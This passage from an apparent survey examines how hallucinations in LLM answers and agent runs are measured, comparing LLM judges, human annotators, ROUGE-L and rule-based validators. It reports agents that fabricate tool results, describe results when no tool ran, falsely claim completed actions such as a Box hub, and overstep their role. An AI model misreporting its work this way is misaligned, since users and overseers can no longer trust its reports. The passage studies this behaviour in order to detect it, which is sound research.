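| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Switching the criterion between correctness and faithfulness changed 29.6% of the labels with the short prompts and 34.2% with the detailed ones. Changing only the amount of detail changed 4.3% of the labels under the correctness criterion and 9.9% under the faithfulness criterion. Adding detail to the faithfulness prompt reduced the judge's agreement with the annotator, as one would expect if the detail helped the judge apply the wrong criterion more thoroughly. A third, even longer correctness prompt did not consistently improve results in the main experiment.

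They also tested directly whether true additions caused the false positives. They took 140 answers that both human annotators had considered free of hallucinations, and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the part that answered the question, without rewriting any words. People checked the results without seeing the references or the judge's labels, and rejected two. The average length of the remaining 138 fell from 48.4 words to 15.6.

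With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Removing the additions cleared 45 answers and caused 4 new false positives. For example, one original answer correctly named *The Catcher in the Rye* as J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, then described its plot and reception. The judge flagged the full answer but accepted the title alone. This is good evidence that additions cause many of the false positives, but they can't be the only cause, since the judge flagged 28 answers both before and after the cuts.

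The exact size of these effects probably won't carry over to other tasks, because the questions were in English and had short references, and the generators were small. The comparisons also treat one annotator's labels as correct, including any mistakes, and nobody recorded how often that annotator had to look facts up. The human rates are not estimates of how often current models hallucinate.

The judges also disagreed with the annotator more often on longer answers. With the correctness prompt, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and 18–19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. They disagreed on 20–23% of the 258 answers, out of 900, that hit the length limit and ended mid-text. Human agreement fell less, from a kappa of 0.83 on complete answers to 0.75 on the cut-off ones, so harder cases probably explain only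 part of the judges' increased disagreement.

### Word overlap can flatter hallucination detectors

Researchers also use automatic labels to test hallucination detectors, which predict whether an answer is wrong without using the reference answer. Many detectors rely on signs of uncertainty in the model. If the errors in the labels match the detector's bias, the detector looks more accurate than it is.

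Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues examined this problem with ROUGE-L in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025). The score is twice the length of the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, divided by the total number of words in both. The shared words don't have to be next to each other. They followed earlier researchers in treating answers that scored below 0.3 as hallucinated.

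The grader would mark the Melbourne answer as hallucinated even though it is correct. The answer has 19 words, the reference has one, and they share one word, so the score is 2 × 1 / 20 = 0.10. The grader can also miss a wrong answer. If the reference is "Security Management is the monthly magazine of ASIS International" and a model writes the same sentence with the wrong title, "Security Technology", eight of the nine words still match, so the score is 16/18, or 0.89.

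Valjakka and colleagues found that the ROUGE-L cut-offs that best matched their human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, while other papers they cite used 0.3 or 0.5. Lowering the cut-off isn't enough to make ROUGE-L agree well with the human labels, since its kappa stayed below 0.5 even when they chose the cut-off using the same answers they tested it on.

Janiak and colleagues had three people label 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to questions from Google searches. The labellers considered only 40.1% of the answers flagged by ROUGE-L to be wrong, compared with 73.6% of those flagged by an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini. Both graders caught 95.7% of the wrong answers. The researchers chose the sample to include cases where the two graders disagreed, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary answers, but the comparison still favours the judge.

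Janiak and colleagues then retested six detectors, using the judge's labels in place of ROUGE-L's. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5. One detector uses perplexity, which measures how unlikely an answer's words were under the model's own probabilities. Its AUROC on Mistral's answers to the Google questions fell from 0.852 to 0.584. They describe this as a 45.9% drop, but they divided by the lower score, and the drop relative to the original score is 31%.

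The effect varied by detector and model. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the same detector's average score over three datasets rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725. The score for semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed for finding arbitrary errors, fell only from 0.782 to 0.712 on Mistral's answers and rose slightly on Llama's.

Answer length probably explains much of why ROUGE-L makes detectors look better than they are. ROUGE-L gives long answers low scores whether they are right or wrong, and several detectors also respond to length. Eigenscore, for example, had a correlation of 0.894 with length on Mistral's answers. A detector that flags long answers will agree with a grader that marks them down. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the content of Mistral's answers four times, adding no new claims, the measured AUROC on the Google questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

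Answer length is partly a real signal of error. Even with the judge's labels, wrong answers tended to be longer. In tests that first gave the models five example answers, the average length of several answers to the same question predicted errors about as well as some more complex detectors. Wrong answers may be longer because a model adds detail to keep a false claim coherent. However, the judge's labels could also be biased by length, which this test would not reveal.

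### Judges of whole agent runs

In Trajel, the dataset of industrial maintenance runs, Badave and colleagues had both an LLM judge and a human reviewer label each run. The judge found hallucinations in 178 of 225 runs (79.1%), and the reviewers found them in 153 of 224 (68.3%). One run had no complete human label. On the 224 runs with both labels, the results were:

| | Reviewer: hallucination | Reviewer: no hallucination |
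|---|---|---|
| Judge: hallucination | 141 | 36 |
| Judge: no hallucination | 12 | 35 |

The judge and the reviewers agreed on 176 runs (78.6%), for a kappa of 0.456. The judge's precision was 0.797, its recall was 0.922 and its F1 was 0.855. That F1 sounds high, but most of the runs contained hallucinations. A program that labelled every run as hallucinated, without reading any of them, would have a precision of 0.683 and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be

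2 × 0.683 × 1 / (0.683 + 1) = 0.812

The judge's F1 score is only 0.043 higher than that of a program that flags every run. F1 ignores the runs that both the grader and the reviewers consider clean, so it doesn't directly measure the program's failure to recognise any clean runs. The judge compares more favourably on kappa, where the program would score 0. But the judge was also poor at recognising clean runs, flagging 36 of the 71 (about half) that reviewers considered free of hallucinations.

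The judge also missed most hallucinations of two types. Reviewers found a logical hallucination, in which the conclusion doesn't follow, in 21 runs, and the judge found it in only 4 of them. For referential hallucinations, which mention something that never appeared in the run, the judge found 3 of 17. Kappa was 0.211 for the logical type and 0.176 for the referential type, compared with about 0.6 or more for the other three types. The judge and the reviewer chose exactly the same set of types in only 82 of the 141 runs where both found a hallucination, though a yes-or-no comparison counts all 141 as agreement.

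Badave and colleagues suggest that the judge did worst on types of hallucination that require connecting several steps. It may also have done poorly because it lacked some tool results. Its prompt has places for the question, the expected answer, and the agent's thinking and final response, but no separate place for tool results. If the recorded thinking left some results out, it would have been hard for the judge to determine whether an agent was referring to something real.

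The judge and the reviewers also seem to have used different criteria. The judge's prompt lists stopping early as a procedural hallucination, while the reviewers' narrower instructions required clear evidence of fabrication. The judge often flagged simple repetition, and sometimes flagged agents that had accurately reported a tool failure. Some of the 36 extra flags may therefore come from a difference in definitions, similar to the one in question answering.

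The human labels have weaknesses as well. Each reviewer's file included the judge's verdict, which they were supposed to ignore until they had reached their own. If some reviewers were influenced by it, the true agreement would be lower than 0.456. There is also no figure for agreement between two reviewers, so readers can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the judge. The experts who labelled runs for *MM-ToolSandBox*, by contrast, didn't see the judges' verdicts.

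### Judging a single action

In MIRAGE-Bench, the judge has an easier task because it grades one action from a saved moment in a run, using scoring rules written for that kind of situation. Zhang and colleagues compared three judge models from 2024 or 2025 with human labels on 160 of these actions. o4-mini, which they used for the published rates, matched the human labels 75.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each matched them 76.9% of the time.

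These percentages are for a three-level score (faithful, incomplete or hallucinated), so they aren't directly comparable with the 78.6% in Trajel. The sample was spread roughly evenly over the three levels, so chance agreement is about one third. That would put o4-mini's chance-corrected agreement at about (0.756 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 0.63.

The judges' accuracy on the hallucinated actions alone was 78.9% for o4-mini, 80.6% for Gemini and 89.5% for Claude. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the judges flagged actions that people considered faithful or incomplete, so we can't tell whether the judges overestimate or underestimate the hallucination rate. Suppose people would find hallucinations in 30% of the actions and o4-mini catches 78.9% of those. The measured rate will be 27% if o4-mini also flags 5% of the other actions, and 38% if it flags 20% of them.

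The judge's scores also varied when the agent's action stayed the same. With random sampling turned on, two new runs of o4-mini matched its original scores 84.9% and 81.9% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues reordered the parts of the prompt and changed its headings, the scores matched the originals 87.5% of the time with one new layout and 77.5% with another. A layout change that alters more than a fifth of the scores could affect a comparison between two agents with similar hallucination rates unless the changes cancel out, although Zhang and colleagues describe the judge as robust.

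The scoring rules can also count a format error as a hallucination. In one group of tests, a coding agent receives a misleading explanation of a bug, and accepting that explanation counts as a hallucination. But the rules also list a missing thought or action as a sign of hallucination, so an agent might be marked as hallucinating because the software couldn't read its output.

### From question answering to agents

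The main lesson from question answering is that an evaluator has to tell the judge whether true but unsupported content counts as a hallucination, and this very probably applies to agents too. A strict faithfulness prompt suits an agent that reports sensor readings, but not one that has to draw on general programming knowledge.

None of these studies tested how much the choice of definition would change an agent's hallucination rate. Badave and colleagues compared people with one version of their judge's prompt, and Zhang and colleagues changed the layout of their judge's prompt but not the criterion. A direct test would use the same runs and the same judge, and change only the definition. For example, a judge could grade Trajel's 225 runs again under the reviewers' narrower instructions. If most of the 36 extra flags disappeared, the mismatch in definitions probably caused them.

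It is also unclear whether agreement keeps falling as the material gets longer. The answers in the question-answering study had at most 128 tokens, while some of the saved moments in MIRAGE-Bench have 10,000. A judge can overlook more in a long run, but it can also use the tool results there to settle some questions without outside knowledge.

Studies of other agent errors suggest that the type of check matters as well as the length. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared three LLM judges with human labels on 200 cases. The judges agreed well with people on whether an agent had read certain files or damaged its environment, but less well on whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action from start to end. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a judge has to work out which of tens of subgoals each step serves, in runs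 of hundreds of steps. Both tasks are closer to judging the logical and referential cases in Trajel than to checking a one-word answer.

Labelling agent runs by hand is slow, and some validation samples are too small to be informative. Trajel's reviewers needed 8 to 12 minutes per run. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two LLM judges labelled 360 runs, and two people checked 12 of them. Neither person found a run in which a hallucination had decided the outcome, so the sample can't show whether the judges would recognise one. Kappa between the two people is undefined because chance agreement is 100%. The judges agreed with each other on 80% of all 360 runs about whether the robots had reasoned wrongly from the available evidence, but their kappa was only 0.17.

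A validated judge may still be unreliable for comparing agents. The precision and recall that Badave and colleagues report for each model imply the following rates for three of the six models in Trajel, with 42 runs each:

| Model | Reviewers' rate | Judge's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model 6 | 52.4% | 64.3% |
| Model 19 | 64.3% | 88.1% |
| Model 17 | 81.0% | 83.3% |

The judge ranks Model 19 below Model 17, while the reviewers rank it well above. Model 19 had many scope hallucinations, in which an agent steps outside its role, and Badave and colleagues think these led the judge to misgrade it.

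An evaluator might try to correct the judge's rates by solving the earlier formula for p:

p = (measured rate − F) / (R − F)

Over the whole dataset, R is 0.922 and F is 0.507. Applying these values gives a corrected rate of 90% for Model 19, even further from the reviewers' 64.3%, and 33% for Model 6, compared with the reviewers' 52.4%. The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with every agent. Here it didn't, although with 42 runs per model, chance could explain much of the difference. Evaluators who want to compare agents therefore need human labels for a sample of each agent's runs.

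## Can checking the record of tool calls replace judgement?

Software can settle some questions that annotators and LLM judges get wrong, such as whether an agent ran a search or whether a tool returned the figure in the answer. But someone first has to specify what a correct run looks like, and much of the judgement goes into that specification. The most detailed evidence comes from Gurram, who built a validator that grades runs by fixed rules, without a language model.

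### Four checks on one task

The validator compares each run with a gold specification, which lists the calls a correct run must make and the values it must report. Most of the tools are simulators whose output depends only on the arguments, so repeating the correct call shows what the agent should have seen. The calendar is an exception because simultaneous runs shared it. As a test, Gurram repeated 10,396 logged calls, and the simulator reproduced every result except for run-time dates in forecasts.

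Some of the tasks are shopping requests. In an invented example, a user asks the agent to compare products A and B, order the cheaper one and report its price. The simulator lists A at $40 and B at $30, so the gold specification requires the agent to look up each product, place one order for B, and report a price of $30.

The validator first checks whether the agent ran every required tool in an acceptable order. Second, it checks whether those calls had the right arguments, ignoring differences such as capitalization and date format. Third, if the task involves changing something, it checks whether the agent made exactly the required changes. Fourth, it checks whether the answer includes every required value, and whether the correct tool results or the user's request support every price, date, name or other value of a type the validator recognises. The validator also allows averages and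 unit conversions. A run is correct only if it passes every check that applies.

| What the agent does | First check it fails |
|---|---|
| Looks up only B, then orders B | Tools |
| Looks up A and C, then orders A | Arguments |
| Looks up A and B, then orders B twice | State |
| Does everything right but reports a price of $25 | Answer |

The fourth check requires more than faithfulness to the agent's own record. If a user asks for the temperature in London and the agent looks up Manchester instead, the answer fails even if it accurately reports what the tool returned, because the validator accepts support only from the correct call.

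Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use a weaker rule. If ent(a) is the set of identifiers, file paths and numbers in answer a, and out(τ) is the set found in the tool outputs of run τ, the answer is grounded if

e ∈ out(τ) for every e in ent(a)

Manchester's temperature would pass this test, since a tool did return it. But the rule needs no gold specification, so an evaluator can apply it to any run with a full log. It also flags an answer that names the right file from memory when the agent never opened the repository. Elkoussy and Perez score correctness separately, so they would count that answer as correct but ungrounded.

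### How the validator changes the scores

The reference answers stored with Gurram's tasks were mostly descriptions of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". An earlier version of the study used a text-matching rule that accepted an answer if it contained the opening of the reference or one of the reference's first few longer words, so an answer that mentioned Mumbai could pass even if it gave the wrong temperature.

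Gurram then scored the same runs with text matching, a majority vote of three LLM judges, and the validator.

| Model | Runs | Text matching | LLM judges | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 35 | 54.3% | 48.6% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 306 | 71.2% | 34.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 306 | 74.2% | 43.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 306 | 60.8% | 20.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 306 | 68.3% | 30.4% | 47.1% |
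| GPT-4o mini | 306 | 52.6% | 28.1% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 306 | 63.4% | 29.4% | 5.6% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of its runs, largely because the harness ended a run as soon as the model wrote a final answer. The validator labelled 51% of the model's runs as fabricated. Text matching passed many of these because their answers included the right city or event.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree:

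τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Seven models make 21 pairs. Text matching and the validator put 12 of them in the same order and 9 in the opposite order, so tau is (12 − 9)/21, or 0.14. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no overall relation. The LLM judges did better, with a tau of 0.52.

The figure of 0.14 depends heavily on o3-mini, which ranks first by validator score and second to last by text matching. o3-mini had only 35 runs, and the 95% confidence interval for its validator score runs from 61.0% to 87.9%. Without it, 11 of the remaining 15 pairs are in the same order in both rankings, which gives a tau of 0.47. The rankings are then somewhat related, but the agreement is still poor for two measures of the same thing.

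The full check needs a complete record of the tool calls. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, lists what the record of each call should contain: the tool, its schema, the arguments, the result, and the later steps that used the result. Gurram had kept only the final answers from the open-weight models, so the validator could apply only the fourth check, the answer check, to them. Of 1,040 runs by other models that the validator scored both ways, 49.4% passed the answer check alone and 41.5% passed the full check.

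### Why the annotators were wrong

Three annotators labelled 100 runs in which Gurram had deliberately changed one argument of the first tool call. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.877, and were unanimous on 91 runs. The validator could grade 85 of these runs. Its kappa against the annotators' majority vote was only 0.53, which would normally count against it.

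But Gurram also compared all 18 disagreements with the replayed tool results. The results supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none. The other two were ambiguous.

The annotators had seen the stored task descriptions but not the correct tool results. In eight of the disputed runs, the agent described a plausible result although no tool had run. In four others, the agent rightly declined to book an occupied slot or cancel an event that didn't exist, and the annotators marked it wrong because the description assumed the action had happened. The annotators agreed with each other partly because they all used the same misleading reference.

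The annotators would probably have caught most of these errors if they had seen the correct tool results, so this doesn't show that software is generally a better grader than people. Gurram also reviewed only the disagreements, with a single adjudicator, so any mistakes the validator and the annotators shared would have gone unnoticed.

The result also complicates the usual way of testing LLM judges, which is to measure their agreement with annotators, because a judge that matched these annotators perfectly would have made the same mistakes. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, kappa with the annotators ranged from 0.21 to 0.72.

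### Judgement moves into the gold specification

Each task came with a stored sequence of supposedly correct calls. Gurram audited these sequences and found that they contradicted the user's request in 360 of the 945 tasks that the validator could check (38%). In some cases, the program that wrote the tasks had picked a product at random for the request and then picked again for the stored answer. In others, it had ignored a condition such as "if it is in stock".

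Gurram therefore derived the gold specification from the request itself, writing a separate parser for each of 38 request templates. With this specification, the models' pooled accuracy was 46.8%. With the stored sequences, it would have been 27.5%. (This switch reportedly changed 16.4% of labels, which is too few to produce a 19.3-point drop, so the two figures presumably cover different sets of runs.)

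Smaller choices mattered much less. Gurram varied 20 of them one at a time, such as whether "3 pm" matches "15:00" and whether an answer may give an average. None changed pooled accuracy by more than 2.7 points or altered the ranking of the models. This is good evidence that the scores don't depend on minor details, but it can't show that the parsers interpreted the requests correctly, because every variation used the same parsers.

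There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. Its only author developed the rules while looking at parts of the same data. It covers old models and simulated tools with few arguments. The validator checks whether a value appears anywhere in the correct results, but not what the value describes. If a user asked for the temperatures in London and Paris, an agent that swapped them might well pass.

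Two earlier versions of the paper relied on text matching and LLM judges. Gurram has since withdrawn several claims from those versions, including that a runtime monitor reduced hallucinations in every model that called tools. The corrections make the current version more credible, but they also show how easily a faulty grader can produce a publishable result. Gurram has released the runs and the code, so others can check the new figures.

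Fixed rules cause similar problems in widely used benchmarks. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 496 graded runs from four sets of tool-calling tests. The experts disagreed with the official grade in 92 cases (18.5%). Some tests that graded by fixed rules had wrong gold answers, rejected valid alternative routes, or looked for an exact string in the agent's reply. Fixed rules repeat such errors every time, but they avoid the variation found in tests with LLM judges. One test with an LLM judge gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8% when Vaghasiya and colleagues repeated the same evaluation 23 times.

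### Checking a call against the workspace

A checker doesn't need a gold specification if it tests only whether a call makes sense in its environment. Shan and colleagues count a coding agent's call as a hallucination if it relies on a false assumption about the workspace. Their program, StateMirror, applies this rule before the call runs. It parses the command and any Python script the command would start, lists conditions such as "this file exists" or "this package defines this name", and then checks each one against the workspace. If it can't determine whether a condition holds, it lets the call pass.

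Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 2,508 suspect calls from failed runs by four coding agents. Human annotators had labelled 1,401 of them as hallucinations. The last row of the table shows calculated results for a program that flags every call.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 0.940 | 0.722 | 0.817 | 0.819 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus as judge | 0.694 | 0.535 | 0.604 | 0.608 |
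| Codex 5.6 Sol as judge | 0.640 | 0.542 | 0.587 | 0.574 |
| Kimi K3 as judge | 0.771 | 0.445 | 0.565 | 0.616 |
| Flag everything | 0.559 | 1.000 | 0.717 | 0.559 |

All three judges are recent models, yet they had a lower F1 than the program that flags everything and only slightly higher accuracy. StateMirror did clearly better on both measures. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per call, compared with more than 14 seconds for each judge.

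The comparison isn't quite fair to the judges, however. StateMirror could inspect the workspace, while the judges received a description of the repository and a summary of earlier edits. It is hard to tell from a summary whether a particular file exists. A judge that could open folders and files might do much better, though it would be even slower.

StateMirror missed 390 hallucinations. In 288 of them, it failed to extract the relevant condition from the code or command, or to reconstruct a file it needed. It also missed a larger share in successful runs. For SWE-agent, one of the four coding agents, StateMirror's recall was 0.858 on the failed runs in this test but 0.532 on a separate set of successful runs, where more of the false assumptions concerned things that existed only while the code was running. An evaluator who used StateMirror to compare failed and successful runs would therefore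 undercount hallucinations more in the successful runs and exaggerate the difference between the two.

### Comparing the system before and after

Pysklo and colleagues ignore the individual calls and look at what the agent changed. They copy every table in the simulated office software's database before and after a run. If B is the set of records before the run and F is the set afterwards, then

added = F \ B

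deleted = B \ F

where \ means "in the first set but not the second". A record with the same identifier but different contents counts as modified.

In one task, a user has two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. The agent has to delete the copy in the wrong folder and tag the other one "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. The evaluator checks for one deleted file and one new tag, regardless of how the agent found the files. It also rejects any other change, except to fields such as timestamps. If the agent deletes both copies, it fails, even though the misfiled copy is gone.

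Under the rule, a single unexpected change also wipes out partial credit, so an agent that meets four of a task's five requirements gets zero instead of 4/5. This is sensible for deletions or messages to the wrong person, but it seems harsh if the agent has only added a harmless reminder to a calendar.

Comparing states shows whether the work got done, but not whether the agent reported it honestly. In the run where Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed to have created a hub in Box, the comparison would show that no hub existed, but it would show the same if the model had told the user it had failed. Pysklo and colleagues therefore grade success by fixed rules but take their hallucination rates from an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash. The judge found hallucinations in 36.8% of runs overall, ranging from 12.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 61.7% for Llama 4 Scout. Unlike the pass rates, these rates have the usual weaknesses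 of a judge's labels.

### Labelling every error by rule

In a simple enough environment, software can label reasoning errors too. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) had two agents sort objects into bins. Each agent had only some of the clues and could reach only some of the bins. A script used the game's logs to label every error, and the researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand.

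Some labels resemble Shan and colleagues' false assumptions, such as moving an object from a bin that doesn't contain it. Others depend on what the agent could have worked out. If object 1 belongs in the same row as object 2, and object 2 in the same column as object 3, then objects 1 and 3 belong on a diagonal. The script makes such deductions from each agent's clues. When an agent chooses the wrong bin, the script labels the error a misunderstanding of the rules if the agent could have deduced the right bin, and a wrong guess if it couldn't. The script can therefore separate poor reasoning from missing information without interpreting the agent's written thoughts.

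Fixed rules remove disagreement between annotators, but the evaluator still has to choose a denominator. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, agents that could both ask for and volunteer clues misunderstood the rules in 28.2% of all steps, or 38.2% of moves. They shared a clue that the other agent already had in 14.0% of all steps, or 59.9% of the times they shared anything. Format errors occurred in 0.19% of steps, probably because Peng and colleagues had trained the model on the required format.

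This method works because the game has four kinds of action and a complete list of rules. Most office and programming tasks have no such list. Peng and colleagues also built a tool that uses the same kind of deduction to filter out bad moves during play, and they acknowledge that adapting it to another domain would require new algorithms.

### Hallucinations that the checks can't reach

An agent can make all the right calls for reasons it has invented. Suppose a coding agent writes, without any evidence, that a memory leak caused a crash, and then opens a file that exists. StateMirror would pass the call because the file is there. Shan and colleagues exclude flawed reasoning from their definition, along with faulty code that runs without an error. Gurram's validator doesn't grade the agent's thoughts either, so a false claim in a thought affects the result only if it leads to a wrong call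 or answer.

Software can't tell from tool calls alone whether an agent misread the user's intent. If a user asks for a meeting "next Friday", software can confirm that the agent booked the 12th, but not that the user meant the 12th. Gurram excluded 25 tasks with relative dates such as "tomorrow" and 15 calendar tasks that didn't give enough detail. One of the two ambiguous disputes with the annotators was about whether an event called "All Hands Meeting" satisfied a request for "All Hands". Real users write many requests like these, and without the study's 38 templates, so a person or a language model would have to interpret each one before the fixed checks could begin.

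Claims in ordinary prose are also hard to check. Suppose an agent looks up two drugs, correctly reports that they interact severely, and adds that taking them with food removes the risk. The validator recognises drug names and severity levels but has no category for advice about food, so it would probably pass the answer. Elkoussy and Perez's rule has a similar gap. An agent could wrongly claim that a function is in a particular file when both appeared in its search results.

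The validator also can't grade questions that the tools don't answer. Gurram excluded 94 general-knowledge questions and five about side effects, which none of the medical tools return. Zhang and colleagues treat questions that an agent has no information to answer as a hallucination risk, so a hallucination rate that excludes them may be too low.

One response is to use fixed checks where they work and a judge for the rest, as Vaghasiya and colleagues do in their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. Software first checks facts such as whether a file exists or a database record has changed. An LLM judge then grades qualities that are hard to write as rules, such as whether the agent explained the outcome clearly. The judge can't overturn a failed check, so an agent that fluently reports an order that never went through still fails.

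Tool-Veritas agreed with experts 95.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the four existing sets of tests, but the tasks differ, so the comparison is only rough. This design still depends on the fixed checks being right. If a check requires the wrong product, as many of Gurram's stored sequences did, an agent that orders the right one will fail, and the judge cannot correct the grade.

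## Do agents that make fewer of these errors complete more tasks?

In most studies that compare successful and failed runs, the successful runs contain fewer hallucinations and format errors. But the difference is often small, and some of it comes from how researchers define and count the errors. Experiments that add or prevent errors are more informative. When a researcher put a wrong but valid argument into a tool call, agents failed many tasks that they otherwise solved. Warning agents about calls that were about to fail saved time and tokens, but the agents didn't complete more tasks.

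### Hallucinated calls in failed and successful runs

Shan and colleagues studied 4,398 runs by SWE-agent, a coding agent, and counted the calls that relied on a false assumption about the workspace. They found at least one such call in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of runs that fixed the software issue.

But failed runs were almost twice as long, so the agent had more chances to make an error. Shan and colleagues don't report rates per action, but we can calculate the averages per run and the rates in the last two rows of this table from their counts.

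| | Failed runs | Resolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 3,560 | 838 |
| Average actions per run | 30.1 | 16.1 |
| Runs with at least one hallucinated call | 46.6% | 32.3% |
| Hallucinated calls, out of all actions | 8,760 of 107,308 (8.2%) | 835 of 13,493 (6.2%) |
| The same, without tool-schema errors | 7,554 of 107,308 (7.0%) | 821 of 13,493 (6.1%) |

The gap per action is only two percentage points, and about half of it comes from calls that didn't match a tool's schema. Failed runs had 1,206 such calls and resolved runs had 14. These calls came from 101 runs, an average of 12 each, so some agents probably repeated the same kind of malformed command many times.

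Length alone could explain the whole difference in the share of affected runs. Suppose the chance of a first hallucinated call is the same at every action. If 32.3% of runs with 16.1 actions contain at least one, the expected share for runs with 30.1 actions is

1 − (1 − 0.323)^(30.1 / 16.1) ≈ 52%

This is more than the 46.6% that Shan and colleagues found in failed runs. The calculation is rough, because runs vary in length and the risk probably changes during a run. Dividing by run length can also understate the harm, since an agent that makes a bad call may need several more steps to recover.

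The sample can't show how much a hallucinated call lowers an agent's chance of success. Of the runs with a hallucinated call, 14% resolved their issue, compared with 23% of runs without one. These aren't success rates, because Shan and colleagues kept at most one failed and one resolved run for each issue. An issue that the agent solved in 19 of 20 attempts therefore contributes one success and one failure, the same as an issue it solved once in 20 attempts.

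The two groups also cover different issues. The failed runs span 3,560 issues and the resolved runs only 838, which were presumably easier on average. Shan and colleagues report that the pattern also holds among issues with both a failed and a resolved run, so difficulty probably doesn't fully explain it.

The runs are a poor guide to the error rates of current agents. They come from a set of 80,036 that the cloud company Nebius collected to train its own models, according to its *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* lists the models that produced them as Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024. It also reports 13,389 successful runs, or about 16 for each solved issue. Shan and colleagues kept one successful run per solved issue.

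### When the definition of hallucination includes failure

The link looks much stronger in Trajel, the dataset of industrial maintenance runs. Badave and colleagues compared human hallucination labels with five yes-or-no flags for the quality of each run. Reviewers found hallucinations in 2.3% of the runs that completed their task and 90.0% of those that didn't. The analysis covers 213 runs, and the published figures imply these counts:

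| | Hallucination | No hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 1 | 42 |
| Task not completed | 153 | 17 |

Hallucination and task failure are linked partly by definition. Procedural hallucinations include claiming to have completed a step that isn't in the record, and an agent can falsely claim to have finished a task only if the task is unfinished. The reviewers' rule against counting failure alone as hallucination reduces this overlap but can't remove it.

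We can test the effect of this overlap by leaving out every run with a procedural hallucination. This removes 95 of the 154 hallucinated runs, and at least 58 of the other 59 didn't complete their task. More than three quarters of the remaining unfinished runs still contain a hallucination, so procedural hallucinations can't account for the whole link between hallucination and unfinished tasks.

The other types overlap with failure too. If an agent reports the wrong temperature for a machine, a reviewer may record a factual hallucination and the benchmark may record an incomplete task because of the same sentence. The flag most strongly linked to hallucination was for clear and justified reasoning. Hallucination rates were 9.1% with this flag and 94.3% without it, but judging a claim unjustified is close to judging it a hallucination. The link was weaker for flags less closely related to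 the definition of hallucination. For example, 43.0% of runs in which the agent retrieved the right data contained a hallucination, compared with 89.6% of other runs.

Even without any overlap, the failure could have caused the hallucination. In the chiller run, for example, the agent could have avoided the hallucination by reporting that the tool had returned nothing, but the user still wouldn't have learned whether the water flow was normal.

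Badave and colleagues suggest using the flags to stop an agent during a run. However, they also say the benchmark produces the flags at the end of each run, so it isn't clear that the same signals would be available early enough.

Comparisons between models can be circular in the same way. When Gurram scored seven models with the validator, the model that fabricated less was also more accurate in 16 of the 21 possible pairs. But the validator marks every fabricated run as wrong, so less fabrication tends to go with higher accuracy because of how the runs are scored. In one of the other five pairs, GPT-4.1 mini was correct more often than GPT-4.1 nano (66.3% of runs versus 56.5%), even though mini fabricated results in 12.7% of runs and nano in none.

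### Tool failures and broken instructions

In a wider comparison, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to check 1,634 runs for particular behaviours. The runs were by models released up to 2025, on three benchmarks. In AssistantBench, agents answer questions by browsing the web; in SciCode, they write scientific programs; and in CORE-Bench, they reproduce the results of published research. The table gives the share of failed runs and the share of successful runs that showed each behaviour.

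| Behaviour | Benchmark | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use failure | AssistantBench | 32.1% | 24.5% |
| | SciCode | 97.7% | 100% |
| | CORE-Bench | 89.7% | 83.9% |
| Instruction violation | AssistantBench | 67.0% | 44.7% |
| | SciCode | 10.5% | 0% |
| | CORE-Bench | 62.8% | 28.1% |

A tool-use failure is a weak predictor of a run's outcome. On SciCode, every successful run had at least one, although a run counted as successful if the agent solved even one part of the problem. Failure rates also depend on the grading rule, which counts any tool-calling error on SciCode but only repeating the same failed action without adapting on AssistantBench.

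Instruction violation rates differ more between failed and successful runs. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, these violations are format errors in the final output. A SciCode run has one if the final answer isn't pure, valid Python, and a CORE-Bench run has one if its results file contains the wrong field names or data types. The example for AssistantBench is closer to a hallucination. An agent finds the nearest bar and says, without checking any source, that it has wheelchair access.

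Some of these differences also follow from the rules. A program with a syntax error can't pass a test, so it isn't surprising that no successful SciCode run had an instruction violation. It is harder to explain why 28.1% of successful CORE-Bench runs had one, since the rule requires the file to match the specification exactly. The judge may have flagged too many runs, or the benchmark may accept files that break the rule. Kapoor and colleagues checked some of the judge's flags by hand, but not those for instruction violations on CORE-Bench.

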